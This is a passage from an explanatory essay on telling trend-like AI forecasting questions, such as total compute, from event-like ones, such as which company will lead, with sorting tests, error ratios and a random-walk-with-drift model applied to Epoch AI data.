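# Sorting AI forecasting questions into trend-like and event-like

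## What the two kinds of question are and why the difference matters

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a written rule, called its resolution criteria, for deciding later what the answer was. Forecasters have written many of these questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some are about a quantity that results from many people's decisions, such as the world's stock of AI chips or the share of firms that use AI. Others are about a single event that may or may not happen, such as a breakthrough, a new law, or one company overtaking another. A forecaster who mistakes one kind for the other will tend to use the wrong method and be far too confident in the answer or not nearly confident enough.

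A forecaster might be asked two questions about the end of 2028: how much computing power will all the world's AI chips have, and which company will have the best AI model?

For the computing question, a forecaster can start from measurements. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs and results, reports in its *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In a July 2026 article quoted in Chip Briefing's semiconductor newsletter, *Weekly*, The New York Times used Epoch's figures to count about 20 million AI chips in the world and project about 200 million by the end of 2028. That projection could easily be off by a factor of two. But even if every chip factory stopped work tomorrow, it would be off by only about a factor of ten, because the existing chips would remain.

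Nothing comparable exists for the question about companies. The nearest match by date is a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *In 2028, will traditional Big Tech be clearly ahead of AI-specific companies*, which compares Google, Facebook and Apple with OpenAI and Anthropic. Forecasters there have given the older companies a 31% chance. The lead has changed hands even over shorter periods. OpenAI held first place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of chatbots, in December 2024, when forecasters began answering Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024). Google had taken first place by the end of September 2025, according to Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025). Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) described an industry whose leaders change every few months.

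The computing question is trend-like because its answer is the level of a measured quantity, and past values of that quantity help predict it better than chance or an assumption of no change. The question about companies is event-like because one particular occurrence, actor or decision settles it, and past values of a series are little help. Both kinds of question can arise from the same data. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that sites belonging to several companies have held the record in that time. The trend gives a reasonable starting estimate of the record in two years, about eleven times its current size, but almost no help in predicting which company will hold it.

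### Why errors cancel in a total

Suppose 100 firms each plan to install one unit of computing power next year, and each typically misses its plan by half a unit, up or down, for its own reasons. One firm might wait for a permit, while another gets a cheap loan and buys more than it intended. The expected total is 100 units. Because the misses are unrelated, many offset each other, and the typical error in the total is the individual error times the square root of the number of firms: 0.5 × √100 = 5 units. The typical error is therefore about 5% for the total, compared with 50% for a single firm. With 10,000 such firms, the error in the total would fall to about 0.5%.

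The other 99 firms have no bearing on whether firm number 37 will carry out its plan, so a forecasting error about that firm can't be cancelled out by errors about the others. If the firm has a 60% chance of going ahead, the best available forecast is 60%, and a forecaster who expects it to go ahead still has a 40% chance of being wrong.

Questions about who leads are harder still, because a small error in a predicted score can change the answer. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. A forecaster who had predicted every company's score to within three points would have forecast the level of the frontier very well but still could not have named the leader. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by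 167 to 164. The rules of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* provide for an exact tie, with the alphabetical order of the companies' names as the last tiebreaker.

The averaging argument requires independent errors and many buyers of roughly similar size, and AI fits neither condition well. A common shock, such as a war that halts chip production, affects every buyer at once and does not average out. Buyers are also concentrated, since Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A series can also be smooth for reasons other than averaging. The record for the largest data center is a maximum rather than a sum, and a likelier reason for its steadiness is that when one company's project slips, a rival's takes the top spot at about the same size.

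### Extending a line on a logarithmic scale

The standard way to project a growing quantity is to plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line on this scale, and extending the line gives the projection. People describe the line's slope by either a doubling time or a yearly factor. A doubling time of D months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/D). When D is 9, the factor is about 2.5, so Epoch's "doubling every nine months" and "2.5 times a year" are the same finding.

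The newspaper's projection covers the 29 months from the end of July 2026 to the end of 2028. At one doubling every nine months, that is 3.2 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 9.3. Twenty million chips would become about 187 million, which rounds to 200 million.

Epoch's nine-month doubling time, though, applies to the computing power of newly sold chips, measured in H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. Chips improve, so computing power grows faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in number from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while their computing power doubled. If the newspaper's 200 million refers to physical chips, it is probably too high. Sales and the installed total can also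 grow at different rates for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, when new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024.

A forecaster also has to choose how much of the past to use. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew by a factor of roughly 6 a year in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and 2.5 a year since. Its earlier estimate for total capacity since 2022 was 3.3 a year. Forecasts using growth rates of 2.5 and 3.3 differ by a factor of 1.7 after two years and 4 after five. Today's level is uncertain too, since most of Epoch's estimates for particular chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of that size in the starting level matters more than the choice of growth rate for roughly the first year and a half, after which the choice of growth rate matters more each year.

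### Base rates, scores and baselines

When there is no trend to extend, forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often events of a given class have happened in the past. Choosing the class is difficult. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Sempere gives the example of someone about to found a startup, who could look up the success rate of startups, of new businesses of any kind, or of their friends' startups. These rates will differ, and there is no rule for choosing the right one.

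A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. This is fairly easy to achieve, since anyone who knows the base rate can give it as their forecast every time. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely cases from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters average the score over many questions, and lower is better.

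On the question *On December 31st, 2024, which organization will have the most intelligent publicly* from Metaculus, another public forecasting site, ten forecasters together gave OpenAI an 81% chance of coming first. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast about OpenAI, this scores (0.81 − 1)² = 0.036 if OpenAI comes first and 0.81² = 0.656 if it does not. Somebody who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. For a quantity such as computing power, the natural measure is instead how many times too high or too low the forecast was.

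A score means little without something to compare it with, so forecasters use a baseline forecast, a mechanical rule that requires no judgement. The two common rules are "no change" and "the trend continues". For the amount of computing power, "no change" is a poor baseline, and the trend is the one to beat. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, noted in a 2013 essay that simple extrapolation had proved hard to beat in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's large collection of political predictions. For the leading company, there is no trend to continue, so "no change" is the only mechanical forecast available. If this rule had been applied to Chatbot Arena in December 2024, the forecast would have been OpenAI, which would have been wrong within ten months.

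A forecaster who always predicts "no change" can also score better for years than one who gives the correct probability. Sempere's example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year, for which the average wait is 50 years. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a perfect Brier score of zero, while one who correctly says 2% scores 0.0004 a year. There is about an 82% chance that ten years will pass without the catastrophe, so over a decade the worse forecaster will usually have the better record. This is a serious problem for using track records to choose whom to believe about rare events, and a better scoring rule doesn't solve it because there are too few events to learn from.

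### How the distinction entered thinking about AI

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, has long argued that the overall growth of computing follows a predictable exponential, even though the fate of particular projects is hard to foresee. By 1989, computer chess had improved steadily for two decades, and MIRI credits those who extended that trend, including Kurzweil in 1990, with predicting almost exactly when a program would beat the human world champion. When David Levy put the same question to participants at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, only one of 43 answers named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen were too early, 28 were too late (eleven of them by 13 years or more), and one was "never". The question was decided by a single match, but the timing depended largely on a trend in playing strength.

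In its essay on when AI will be created, MIRI considered whether extrapolating a trend could also work for human-level AI. This would require a measure that improves regularly enough to extrapolate and that, at some level, reliably implies human-level AI has arrived. MIRI knew of no such measure. Hardware progress was regular enough, but having enough computing power does not guarantee that anyone knows what software to run on it.

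The essay then listed developments that could speed progress up or slow it down, among them an end to Moore's law (the long-running improvement in computing power per dollar), a societal collapse, a breakthrough in neuroscience, and a "Sputnik moment" that sets governments racing. Most of the developments listed are event-like, but one, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, would show up as a gradual bend in the trend itself. MIRI did not claim to know which of them would happen or in what order, so it thought nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away.

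The essay uses an example from mathematics to show that even experts can misjudge when single discoveries will come. In the early 1920s David Hilbert, one of the best mathematicians alive, reportedly told an audience that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that a certain number built from the square root of two is transcendental. He had the order backwards. The transcendence proof came a few years later, Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when MIRI wrote.

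In his 2018 research agenda for AI governance, Allan Dafoe called for something close to MIRI's second property, arguing that forecasting questions should be accurate indicators of the events people care about. If the important event (E) occurs, the target named in the question should almost certainly be reached (Y), and if E does not occur, the target should almost certainly not be reached (P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1). A target fails this test if developers can reach it by some trick, or if reaching it depends mostly on whether researchers happen to adopt it as a symbolic goal. A quantity that follows a very smooth trend can also fail. Computing power is one of the most regular quantities in AI, but a good forecast of it for 2028 still leaves open what that year's models will be able to do.

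### What depends on the sort

The kind of question largely determines the forecasting method. For total computing power, it is useful to get the data series right and debate the growth rate. That work would help little in predicting which company will lead, where it is better to list the candidates, look at how often the lead has changed hands, and spread the probability among them.

The two kinds of question differ in the type of uncertainty as well as the amount. Suppose computing power grows from mid-2026 to the end of 2028 at a rate somewhere between doubling every year and Epoch's older figure of 3.3 times a year. It would then reach between about 5 and 18 times its starting level. That range is wide, but it rules out many outcomes, and better data would narrow it. An honest forecast of which company will lead in two years is a list of several names, none close to certain, and probably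 no amount of research would reduce the list to one.

The difference also affects planning. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year, it increases tenfold in two and a half years, compared with about three years and four months if it doubles each year. An electricity company deciding when to build power stations can work with that ten-month uncertainty by planning for a date and revising it as new figures come in. A business choosing an AI supplier has no such date to plan around. Axios warns that the wrong choice can mean millions of dollars spent on a model that is out of date by the end of the quarter. The sensible precaution is a contract that lets the business switch suppliers, which is useful whichever company takes the lead and whenever it does.

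## How to decide which kind a question is

A forecaster can sort most questions with seven tests, taken in order. The first three concern the quantity behind the question and whether its past values have helped predict later ones. The other four check for a person, company, rule or accident that could decide the answer regardless of the trend. A question that passes the first three tests but fails a later one is often two questions, one about a level the forecaster can project and one about an event that needs its own probability.

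### 1. How many separate decisions add up to the answer?

Errors cancel in a total only if many people decide separately, so the forecaster should count decisions, not items. The world's roughly 20 million AI chips reflect fewer than 20 million decisions, because one company may order a hundred thousand at a time. The five largest owners' share of computing power has also risen, from 63% in early 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate to 71% in late 2025. Total computing power is therefore still trend-like by this test, but less clearly than the number of chips suggests. The forecaster can measure how concentrated ownership is with a concentration index, which adds up the squares of the owners' shares.

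The share of US firms using AI is clearly trend-like, since each firm counts once and no single firm can move the total much. Whether Congress passes a law on frontier AI (the most capable models) is event-like. Hundreds of legislators vote on it, but they all vote on the same text, and a few party leaders can block the vote.

### 2. Is there a long, consistently measured series?

A short record can't show whether growth is lasting or a temporary surge. A sensible minimum is a record as long as the forecast horizon, which is the time from making a forecast to the date it is about. Epoch AI's series for the largest data center starts in August 2024, so it only just supports a forecast for the end of 2028.

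The measure also has to keep the same meaning. Computing power per dollar can be ambiguous because, as Sempere points out, an "operation" can involve 64-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and some people count a combined multiplication and addition as one operation while others count two. Dollars can be unclear too, since a startup might raise $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pay the same sum back to them for chips and data centers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) keeps its series consistent by using theoretical peak speed at 32-bit precision and purchase prices in 2024 dollars. However, the series omits electricity and cooling costs, and modern training mostly uses lower precision.

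The companies and years that a trend covers matter as much as how the quantity is defined. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, while its estimate for all major chip designers since 2022 is 3.3-fold. Over three years, those two rates give answers that differ by a factor of three. Even in a single year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI.

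### 3. Did extrapolation beat "no change" at this horizon?

A trend that looks smooth on a chart may not have been predictable in advance. A forecaster can check with a backtest, which means making a forecast from only the data that existed at an earlier date and comparing it with what happened.

In 2023, the quarterly additions to computing power in Epoch AI's series grew sixfold. A forecaster who extended that rate for two more years would have predicted 36-fold growth, but the additions then grew 2.5-fold a year, or about 6.3-fold in total. The trend forecast would have been 5.8 times too high, only slightly closer than a forecast of no change, which would have been 6.3 times too low. Epoch's rate of 2.3-fold a year would have come within 20%, but Epoch calculated it partly from data collected after 2023, so the forecaster could not have used it.

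Extrapolating the trend works less well for rental prices. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives the hourly price of renting an Nvidia H100 as $3.28 on September 7, 2026, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier. At that pace, the price would have reached about $4.20 by mid-October. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two figures for mid-October, $2.74 from actual transactions and $3.53 from advertised rates. These come from different indexes than the September price, so they don't establish whether rents fell, but a forecast of no change would have been closer to both than the trend was.

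The usual long-run assumption that a chip rents for less as it ages also failed in 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, cited sharp price swings when it announced contracts that would let companies lock in their rental costs.

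### 4. Does a name or a threshold decide the answer?

Even with a good forecast of a level, you can't be sure which company leads, or whether the level will cross a threshold close to the forecast. Thresholds far from the forecast don't have this problem.

Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists a prediction market with several score thresholds on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Suppose a forecaster expects a top score of 1,500 and is typically wrong by 20 points. With the same knowledge in each case, the forecaster would put the chance of reaching 1,450 at over 99%, 1,500 at 50%, and 1,550 at under 1%.

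When the question is about when a quantity will cross a threshold, its growth rate also matters. If the quantity grows 2.5-fold a year, being wrong about its level by a factor of 1.7 shifts the date by about seven months. If it grows by 20% a year, the same error shifts the date by about three years.

### 5. Could one actor flip the answer within the horizon?

Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, which rents out computing power, told customers it would raise its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, 2026. One management decision settled what Nebius would charge, but it could barely move EconoTimes's mid-October median of the rates advertised by 34 providers.

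Sometimes an actor can also change the answer to one question but not to another about the same data. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra, the top score on Epoch's Capabilities Index in September 2026 would have been only two points lower, at 164 instead of 166, but Anthropic would have been in first place.

The horizon matters because some decisions take time to have an effect. Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes the question of whether China will invade Taiwan, where manufacturers make almost all the chips used for the most advanced training. An invasion in November 2028 could ruin a forecast of chip sales in 2029 but would hardly change the amount of computing power installed by the end of 2028.

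### 6. Would publishing the forecast change the outcome?

Forecasts can help bring about what they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't stay on the curve. A trend like this is steadier than the technology alone would make it, but it could break suddenly if the companies abandoned the schedule together.

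Warnings tend to work the other way. If a forecast of a catastrophe persuades people to take precautions and the catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecast looks wrong even if it was right. Sempere notes that a forecaster could instead estimate the risk if nobody takes precautions, but nobody can check that estimate once people take them. Few AI forecasts have this much influence. The test matters mainly when the people reading the forecast also decide the outcome.

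### 7. Could an unrelated cause settle the question?

The market on reaching a given Chatbot Arena score resolves "No" if the leaderboard permanently disappears, so its traders are betting partly on whether the website survives. Polymarket avoids this in its market on the leading company by switching to another source.

Small differences in wording can also change the winner. Chatbot Arena has a style control setting that corrects for features such as the length and formatting of answers. Accrue's market *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)* used the corrected scores for December 31, 2025, while its market *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* used uncorrected ones, so different companies could have ranked first under the two markets' rules on the same day. Developers can exploit such details. Sarma and colleagues recount that Meta submitted a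 version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversational style, which differed substantially from the version it released.

The answer to a question can depend on the source used to settle it. For example, "Will an H100 rent for more than $3 an hour in mid-October 2026?" resolves yes by advertised rates and no by transaction prices. The question writer can prevent this ambiguity by naming the index, its settings and a substitute in case it closes. Where no rule will work, Sempere suggests a "resolution council", a panel that judges the answer. This avoids silly outcomes, but forecasters must then also predict how the panel will judge.

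### Dividing the error by the precision needed

The tests show what can go wrong with a trend, but not whether the trend is good enough to use. For that, the forecaster can compare two numbers:

ratio = typical past error of extrapolation at this horizon ÷ largest error the decision can tolerate

A ratio well below 1 means the question is trend-like for that purpose. If the ratio is near 1, the trend is useful only as part of a wide range. If it is well above 1, the decision should not depend on the trend. For quantities that grow by multiplication, both errors are factors, so the forecaster uses the ratio of their logarithms.

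One example is the question of how much total AI computing power there will be at the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a starting level of just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Three years of growth at 2.5-fold a year leads to about 230 million, and at 3.3-fold to about 540 million, a gap of a factor of 2.3. Many backtests would give a more careful estimate of the error, but the gap is a rough substitute. Dividing the log of the gap by the log of the error the user can tolerate gives log 2.3 ÷ log 10, or about 0.4, for a government that needs only the right power of ten. For a parts supplier that needs a forecast within a factor of 1.5, the ratio is about 2. Only the government can treat the question as trend-like, though the forecast is the same for both.

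The ratio also depends on which past error is used. The forecaster who extended the 2023 surge was wrong by a factor of 5.8 after two years, and using that error raises even the government's ratio to about 0.8.

The ratio can only be worked out for a particular decision, and Sempere complains that AI forecasting questions are rarely tied to one. One of his examples is a Metaculus question about how many papers on language processing researchers will post online by 2030. The number of papers has been measured over time, but it is hard to name anyone who would act differently if the forecast were wrong by half.

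### Eight questions put through the tests

The precision in each row of the table is an illustration, and a reader with a different decision should replace it.

| Question | For a trend | Against a trend | Error ÷ precision needed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing power, end of 2028 | Measured growth; existing chips remain | Five owners hold most of it; the growth rate has changed | 0.4 for a factor of 10; 2 for a factor of 1.5 | Trend-like for rough planning |
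| Largest single training run by the end of 2027 | Growth of about 5-fold a year since 2020 | One company can delay it or keep it secret | At least 0.35 for a factor of 10; 1.2 for a factor of 2 | Trend-like to the nearest power of ten |
| Price of a GPU-hour in a year | Many buyers and sellers | "No change" beat the trend; indexes disagree | 1.3 (H100) to 4.3 (H200) for a factor of 1.25 | In between |
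| Share of US firms using AI in a year | Each firm counts once | A new survey wording can break the series | Probably below 1 for 5 percentage points | Trend-like |
| Top score on a capability index in a year | Several companies are close to the top | The index's makers may revise it | At least 0.4 for 5 points | Trend-like |
| Leading company at the end of 2027 | None for the name | One release or a tie rule can decide it | No meaningful ratio | Event-like |
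| Binding US federal law on frontier AI by the end of 2028 | None | A few politicians can block it; "binding" needs a definition | No meaningful ratio | Event-like |
| Catastrophic AI incident by the end of 2028 | Counts of smaller incidents may help | One accident or attack decides it; warnings may prevent it | No meaningful ratio | Event-like |

Some of the ratios are better supported than others. Those for the GPU-hour use the rise in rents between January and September 2026, while the one for firms is only a judgement. For the training run, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year, so a six-month delay to the record run would lower the year-end figure by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, if no rival filled the gap. The index row assumes that the best model is missing, which would have lowered the figure by two points in September 2026. The training-run and index ratios are minimums, because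 the trend could also change.

The price of a GPU-hour fits neither kind. Many people's decisions set it and several firms measure it, but its recent direction didn't help predict it. The best starting forecast is today's price with a wide range around it.

A small change to a question can move it to another row. "Who will be first on Chatbot Arena on December 31?" has one winner, while "Who will be first at some point this year?" can have several and depends less on the timing of a release. Sempere defines a "leading lab" as any lab that, in the past two years, has done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest at the time. Many companies contribute to the number of such labs, and a forecaster can follow it from year to year without guessing who is ahead.

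Aggregating events also makes a question more trend-like. A catastrophic cyberattack is event-like, but pollsters can track the share of US adults who experience a cyber incident. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found no detectable increase in that share between June and September 2026. Two polls are too few to establish a trend, and a low share would not rule out a catastrophe.

The forecast horizon matters because "no change" is an excellent forecast of which company will lead tomorrow but a poor one for two years from now.

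### Is the split real?

It isn't clear whether the distinction between trend-like and event-like questions reflects a real difference between kinds of process, reflects only the limits of what forecasters know, or divides a continuum at a convenient point.

The best argument for a real difference between the two kinds of question is that some limits on prediction don't seem to depend on who is predicting. In *Superforecasting* (2015), which Sempere quotes, Tetlock wrote that he, Nassim Taleb and Daniel Kahneman agreed there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict events ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky guess. Tetlock attributed this to nonlinear systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. A better model wouldn't help much, because nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

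Sempere also mentions a 2023 study in which experts forecast "slow-motion variables" in world politics 25 years ahead and achieved a Brier score of 0.07. This suggests that slow processes stay predictable for much longer. But the score alone isn't strong evidence of skill, because if about 7.6% of the events happened, giving every event a 7.6% chance would also have scored 0.07.

The opposing view is that "event-like" only means "not yet understood". A company's staff know the planned release date of a model when outsiders can only guess it. Weather forecasts have improved because people applied supercomputers and research to them. Sometimes a jump comes from the way an ability is measured. Sarma and colleagues cite Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who found that apparently sudden new abilities in language models turned into smooth improvement when they scored the probability of the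 right answer instead of counting only fully correct answers. For example, if a task has ten steps and a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 97%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 35% to 74%.

Sempere describes a spectrum, with coin flips and blackjack at one end and turbulent physical systems at the other. Weather's position between them keeps changing. A spectrum fits the ratio, which can take any positive value, and it accommodates GPU rents, which are hard to classify. A law either passes or doesn't, and no finer measurement turns that outcome into a level, but how well people can predict it still varies by degree. For example, the passage of a bill awaiting the signature of a president who has promised to sign it is far more predictable than next year's GPU rents.

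The continuum is the most useful view for sorting because it makes the answer depend on the horizon, the decision and what the forecaster knows. The other two views matter when deciding whether to pay for more research. More data are worth buying if better data have been shrinking the errors, as with weather. If years of effort have not shrunk them, the money is probably better spent preparing for several outcomes.

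Sempere suspects that AI is a field where often nobody has thought of the right hypothesis, and notes that forecasters in general failed to foresee the rise of large language models. A ratio calculated from past errors can't account for this problem, because those errors don't include any caused by a kind of disruption that has never happened.

### Common sorting errors

One common mistake is to be as confident about who will lead as about what the top score will be. A forecaster who makes it will have a record of predicting scores well but predicting winners less accurately than if they had assumed the current leader would stay ahead.

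The reverse mistake is to assume a total can't be known because its parts can't be. Someone who can't tell which data centers will open on time may refuse to estimate how much computing power will exist next year, or give a range so wide that the answer always lands near the middle. Ranges much wider than past errors are a sign of this mistake.

A forecaster who fits a trend to a surge will have to keep revising in the same direction, as anyone who kept extending the growth of 2023 would have done. Counting items instead of decisions is harder to notice, because the forecasts can look accurate for years. Then a single delay at Nvidia, whose chips account for over 60% of the total by Epoch AI's estimate, makes the forecasts for many different buyers fail in the same quarter.

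Finally, people can mistake a difference in wording for a disagreement about the future. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. When two forecasts are that far apart, it helps to compare their definitions before looking for a flaw in either trend.

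## Projecting compute, hardware prices and training costs

Computing power, hardware prices and training costs suit trend forecasting better than almost anything else in AI, because people have measured them for years and they tend to change by a fairly steady percentage each year. Extending the trend is easy, but estimating how far the outcome might fall from it is harder. The best-tested method for making that estimate comes from the price histories of older technologies such as transistors and solar panels.

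### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. If y(t) is the logarithm in year t, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n(t) is that year's random shock, with typical size σ. Forecasters can use the same model for a growing quantity, where μ is positive. A drift of 1.5 means the quantity grows by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, each year.

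Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage leaves chip deliveries 30% lower than expected one year, deliveries grow at the usual rate from that lower level. Someone who forecasts by extending a straight line fitted to the whole series assumes instead that the quantity will soon return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short horizons. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest value, even if it lies well off the line.

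To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. With m yearly changes to learn from, the estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by m. The variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, which add the same amount of variance each year. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year, so its variance grows with the square of the horizon. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and the drift term is larger beyond that, so a record should be at least as long as the forecast horizon.

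### The backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including computer memory, solar panels and Japanese beer. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For the other 53, they ran a backtest from every possible past year, using only the previous five yearly changes each time. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

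The errors grew with the horizon in roughly the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to cluster. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next, and a θ of 0.63 matched the errors well. The forecasts also improved as they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most Farmer and Lafond could test properly. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though few of the histories were long enough to check.

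The choice of technologies makes these results a little better than a real forecaster could expect. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide whether it was improving, which nobody could have done at the time. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The backtest is therefore better evidence about how much a lasting trend varies than about whether a new trend will last.

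More elaborate methods haven't helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with Wright's law, which ties a technology's cost to how much of it manufacturers have produced. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction. Experts can do much worse; Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades they underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by a factor of about three.

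### An example with growth of 4.5-fold a year

Suppose a quantity has grown 4.5-fold a year for ten years, slightly slower than the computing power of the largest AI training runs. With an illustrative σ of 0.5, annual growth falls between 2.7-fold and 7.4-fold in about two years out of three.

Three years ahead, the central forecast is 4.5³, or about 91 times today's level. The variance is 0.25 × (3 + 9/10) = 0.975, so the standard deviation is 0.99. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side, which is 1.94 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 6.9. The band therefore runs from about 13 to about 630 times today's level.

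That band is too narrow, because it ignores the clustering of good and bad years. Farmer and Lafond's corrected variance is

σ² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

With θ at 0.63, the variance rises to 1.54 and the band runs from about 8 to 1,040. If the forecaster also had to estimate σ from the same ten changes, the band would widen to about 5.5 to 1,500.

A range this wide is still useful to a planner. The quantity will almost certainly be several times larger in three years, so assuming no growth would be a mistake. The planner can also estimate the probability of exceeding a threshold. With the 8-to-1,040 band, there is about an 81% chance that the quantity will be more than 30 times today's level in three years, which would help a legislator choose the size of training run that companies must report.

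The same planner can't use the forecast to decide how much equipment to buy, since the top of the band is 130 times the bottom. The forecast is more useful for estimating dates, because at 4.5-fold growth a year, each edge of the band is about 19 months of growth from the centre. A plan to act when the quantity reaches a certain level will usually turn out better than a plan to have a fixed amount ready in year three.

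### Where the main series stand

Most of the current data come from Epoch AI. The growth rates are from its *Trends in AI* (2026) dashboard, updated that November, and its separate pages on data centers and chips. Training compute in the table means the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Latest level |
|---|---|---|---|
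| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold since 2020 (90% range 4 to 6) | 5.2 months | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest known run |
| Computing power of AI chips in the world | 3-fold in 2025 | 7.6 months | Just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3-fold since August 2024 | 7 months | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
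| Electrical power of the largest data center | 2.3-fold since mid-2024 | 10 months | Nearly 1 gigawatt |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold since 2023 (90% range 1.36 to 1.66) | 1.7 years | 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar in late 2025 |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | Companies rarely publish it |

These rates are reasonably consistent with each other. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, training costs should grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch's figure of 3.5. The largest data center's computing power is growing faster than its electricity use, which implies that computing per watt is improving by about 40% a year.

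Some of the levels are less reliable than the growth rates. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing 5-fold a year after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, more than eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have done larger runs without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their size. A forecaster who starts from Grok 4 should allow for both possibilities.

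For data centers, a forecaster can check the trend against construction plans. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the record for a single site doubled every seven months from November 2026, it would be about 6 million by then. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so a site that could reach 6 million in time should already be under construction. Epoch AI searches satellite images and permits for such sites, but *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so it could miss one. For the next year or two, counting sites under construction is probably a better guide than the trend.

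Growth in computing power depends on budgets as well as engineering. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold and power needs doubled each year. Much of this growth would disappear if companies stopped increasing their budgets, even if chips kept improving at the same rate.

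### A band for chip performance per dollar

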